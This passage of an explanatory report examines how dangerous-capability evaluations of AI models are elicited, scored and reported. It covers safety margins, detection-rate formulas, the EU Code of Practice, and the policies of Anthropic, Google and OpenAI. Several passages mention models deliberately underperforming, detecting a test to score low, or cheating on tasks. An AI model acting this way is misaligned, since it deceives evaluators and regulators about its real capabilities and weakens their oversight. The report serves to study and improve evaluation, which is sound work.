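A developer can answer most of these objections by deciding which specifications are relevant before taking the maximum. A specification is relevant only if its scoring rule measures the harm in question and the attackers in the threat scenario could have its budget and build its scaffold. If lenient scoring counts attacks that would fail in practice, only the four strict results are relevant, and the highest is 48%. If attackers would have only the low budget, the highest is 32%, even with lenient scoring.

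The dispute is then about attackers' resources, which people can collect evidence on. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving out the high token budget.

A developer can also respond in stages. It could tighten its controls when any relevant specification exceeds the threshold, and add more expensive safeguards if new attempts confirm the result. OpenAI took the first step in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. A false alarm does much less harm when the response is staged, which weakens the case against using the maximum.

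### Can a low score show that an AI model is below the threshold?

Even a confirmed maximum is only the best result the evaluators found. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations therefore establish lower bounds on capability, never upper bounds. One of their reasons is that models can learn during a task from the material they are given. A model that narrowly fails at every part of an attack may look safe but could pick up the missing skill from examples an attacker includes in the prompt.

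Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that fine-tuning can always overcome deliberate underperformance. Evaluators can train a model on known types of security flaw, but they have no examples of types nobody has discovered yet. They conclude that an evaluation can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that developers should not rely on evaluations as their main way of ensuring safety.

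There is a reply for cases in which people misuse an AI model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from an AI safety research organisation, calls it "human-bounding elicitation". A red team, which is a group of testers who play the attackers, tries to elicit the dangerous capability. The argument is then

attackers' best result ≤ red team's best result < threshold

The evaluation provides evidence for the second inequality. The first is an assumption about people, and it needs several conditions.

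The red team has to be at least as capable as the attackers it represents, in numbers as well as skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack. Numbers matter because finding a good method is partly luck. If each serious effort has a 0.5% chance of finding one, 100 testers making one effort each have a 39% chance of finding at least one between them, while 1,000 attackers have a 99% chance.

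Governments are harder to represent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the capabilities of the best-resourced states are classified, so a developer cannot know whether its red team matches them. They accept that such a state may have little use for an AI model that is no better than its own experts. That changes if the model exceeds human ability or makes large-scale automated attacks cheap.

An evaluation result also applies only while the AI model and its surroundings stay the same, but scaffolds and training methods improve after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure on its own servers can repeat the evaluation with the newer methods and restrict the model if it appears more dangerous.

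A developer that publishes the weights can repeat the evaluation too, but it cannot take the AI model back. Redwood Research accepts that no red team can stand in for the entire research community, but argues that a team could still keep up with lone attackers because both can read the same published research. However, a team that tests an AI model before release cannot use research from the following year.

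Finally, the AI model has to perform as well for the red team as it would for an attacker. If it detects the test and underperforms, the score could be too low even if the team is more skilled than every attacker. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, which needs its own evidence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart accept the reply in principle, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important threats or failing to elicit what AI models could do. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Both positions imply that a low score supports only a claim about specified attackers, the methods available to them and a specified period. OpenAI's researchers came fairly close to this with gpt-oss by specifying the attacker's skills and budget.

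### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance that a developer leaves between the threshold and the highest score it will accept as being below the threshold. Google's alert thresholds work in this way. A simple version of the condition is

score + sampling error + present elicitation gap + later improvement < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 40%, and the developer allows 5 points for sampling error, 5 for the gap between its elicitation and the best current methods, and 10 for improvements in elicitation before the next test. The highest acceptable score is then just under 20%. Without the last allowance, it would be just under 30%, and an AI model that scored 28% would pass. If both elicitation estimates were right, the best current methods might get 33% from this model, and later methods might get 43%, which is above the threshold, without any change to its weights.

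The allowance for later improvement is necessary because people may use the AI model for years after it is tested, while scaffolds improve and large token budgets become cheaper.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a margin for both present and future errors. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must consider under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, capability improvements after the assessment, and how safeguards might fail. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code gives no figure.

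Some company policies have been vague about this too. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release an AI model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Outsiders can check such a judgment only if the company explains what distance it considers sufficient.

Retesting older AI models with newer methods would give the best evidence for how large a margin should be. But one result suggests that margins have limits. Barnett and Thiergart note that GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of hacking challenges rose from 5% in the original benchmark to 100% with a new scaffold and repeated attempts. A margin wide enough to cover that increase would leave almost no AI model below the threshold. A developer therefore has to improve its elicitation first and use the margin for the uncertainty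 that remains.

Frequent testing allows a smaller margin, because methods have less time to improve between tests. Under the Code, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a report if they have reason to think their case for safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or evaluation methods have materially improved.

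Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic objection that an alert threshold gives a useful warning only if some weaker capability appears well before the dangerous one. The gap could be smaller than expected, or both capabilities could appear together, for example because a new elicitation method improves both at once. Gemini 3 Pro showed the hoped-for pattern, solving nearly all the separate hacking challenges before it could complete a full attack, but this one case doesn't show how long the warning will last.

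### How likely are the tests to miss a crossing?

The right margin also depends on how often tests miss a capability that is present. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale, use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate (the maximum rule again), and assume that tests never give false alarms.

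Each level of danger u has a test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests at that level detect a capability that the AI model has. If the AI model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance of a miss is exp(−r × distance past the threshold), so it falls as the tests become more sensitive and as the AI model moves further past the threshold.

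One of their cases has a threshold at level 5 and a scale that ends at 10. It corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above that, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build tests for the most severe dangers. For an AI model at level 10,

P(miss) = exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) ≈ 41%

If sensitivity stayed at 0.5 for the harder tests too, the chance of a miss would be exp(−2.5), or about 8%. The tests just above the threshold are the same in both cases, so the harder tests account for the entire difference. When Bova and colleagues move the threshold to a level where sensitivity is already low, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%.

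If the sensitivity r is constant, the formula gives a probability of exp(−rd) that the tests underestimate the danger by more than d. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance that the underestimate exceeds the margin would need a margin of about 3/r, which is 1.5 units if r is 2 and 6 units if r is 0.5.

These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of either set of published evaluations they looked at, one by METR and the other by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Testing elicitation methods on models with a deliberately hidden ability might give a rough estimate of sensitivity.

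Bova and colleagues assume that new tests at a given level succeed or fail independently of the old ones. If all the tests use the same weak scaffold, they will tend to fail together, and adding more will help less than the formula predicts. Trying a different scaffold may then do more to prevent a miss than writing more tasks. Bova and colleagues also assume that there are no false alarms, which is untrue whenever a grader accepts wrong answers or cheating goes undetected.

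People can also ignore a correct warning. Bova and colleagues describe how staff on a tight deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false positives and then look for evidence to justify doing so. A developer can make this harder by deciding beforehand how many new attempts would confirm or overturn a surprising result.

### What the rules and companies require

The appendices to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), require developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Elicitation must match both what the relevant attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model, including its scaffold and tools. This is close to the condition that human-bounding elicitation needs.

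Evaluators must also have enough time, computing power and engineering support, including help finding software faults and refusals that lower the score. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate.

The Code is less demanding about specification sensitivity. Developers have to show that their results are free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. The Code lists many ways to do this, and repeating an evaluation under different conditions, with individual parts varied, is only one of them. A developer could rely on others, such as large samples and careful reading of transcripts, and never find out that a different scaffold would have changed the conclusion.

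Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it elicited and scored each relevant evaluation. The report must also state the conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. A developer whose conclusion depends on a small token budget could reasonably list a larger budget as one of these conditions.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would usually miss a rare problem. If the model cheated in 2% of attempts, five random samples would contain no cheating about 90% of the time.

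Following the Code is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act's rules, which the European Commission was due to begin enforcing on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Anthropic's current policy relies on a detailed argument instead of a fixed test. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluation results and its reasoning about each threat. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough, and in some cases the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. One threshold, for automated AI research, does include numbers. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress.

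Google and OpenAI treat uncertainty differently. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk, so the outcome depends on how much evidence Google requires to conclude that a threshold has not been reached. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that the company can act on uncertainty alone, although one decision does not commit it to doing so again.

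Developers differ in how much they publish about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers in November 2025 (*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The table shows its findings for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reports. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
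|---|---|---|
| Computation and attempts | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test, extended reasoning in CBRN tests | Twelve attempts in cyber tests, several attempts in AI research tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a cyber benchmark | Used where relevant, but the tests are not specified |
| Prompts | Revised after analysis of failures in CBRN tests | Used where relevant, but the tests are not specified |
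| Tools | CBRN and cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Helpful-only version | CBRN tests | Used where relevant, but the tests are not specified |

A reader can therefore connect more of Anthropic's techniques with particular results. If GPT-5 got a low score on a biology test, the reader would not know whether OpenAI had used the helpful-only version for that test. But the comparison covers only which techniques the developers reported, not how much each one changed the score.

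Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer in one area, AI research tasks, where it mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, two ways of dividing about 32 hours. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for AI models from the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). All these reports are about a year old, and the leading developers have since released newer models.

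### What a report should state

A reader who wants to judge how sensitive a result is needs to know:

- which version of the AI model the evaluators tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- which attackers the elicitation was meant to match, and why the evaluators believe that it did
- which scaffolds, prompts and tools they tried, including those that failed, and the score with each
- the token budget, the number of attempts and submissions, any feedback, and whether the score was still rising at the largest budget
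- how they scored refusals, broken attempts and cheating, and how often each occurred
- the number of successes and attempts for each task, so that others can combine the results differently
- which choices they made before seeing the results
- what the error bars cover
- the safety margin, and the smallest change in specification that would reverse the conclusion

The last item is probably the most useful for a decision. In the invented example, an evaluator who started with scaffold A, the high budget and strict scoring would report 32%, and add that switching to either scaffold B or lenient scoring would take the AI model past the threshold. A reader could then ask whether either change was realistic.

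Most of this costs little, because evaluators already have the information in their logs. New attempts cost more, but even the $48,000 grid of scaffolds and prompts would cost far less than developing a leading AI model. Staff time may be the tighter limit, since people have to build each scaffold and read the transcripts.

No developer could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial with human participants for every combination of AI model and instructions, but a report on such a trial can at least include the results of several reasonable analyses of the same data.

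Publishing some details would be dangerous. A prompt that draws out instructions for making a toxin could help an attacker, and a transcript of a successful attack could show others how to repeat it. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. But most items on the list are numbers or general descriptions. Stating that a score rose from 20% to 48% with a better scaffold and a larger budget helps an attacker much less than publishing the scaffold would.

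Developers can give the hazardous details to a regulator or an independent reviewer. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information. If a developer used that exception to keep its scaffold secret, it could still run the scaffold on a harmless public benchmark and publish the score beside that of a well-known open scaffold. This would give readers some evidence of the secret scaffold's quality.

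Anthropic promises to note each redaction and to try to give a brief reason for it. It also plans to let outside reviewers judge whether the redactions are reasonable, but this review is compulsory only if the company's oversight trust requests it, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could therefore redact most of the biology evidence for a model below that threshold without triggering a compulsory review, even though biology is where readers are most likely to need someone else to check the details.
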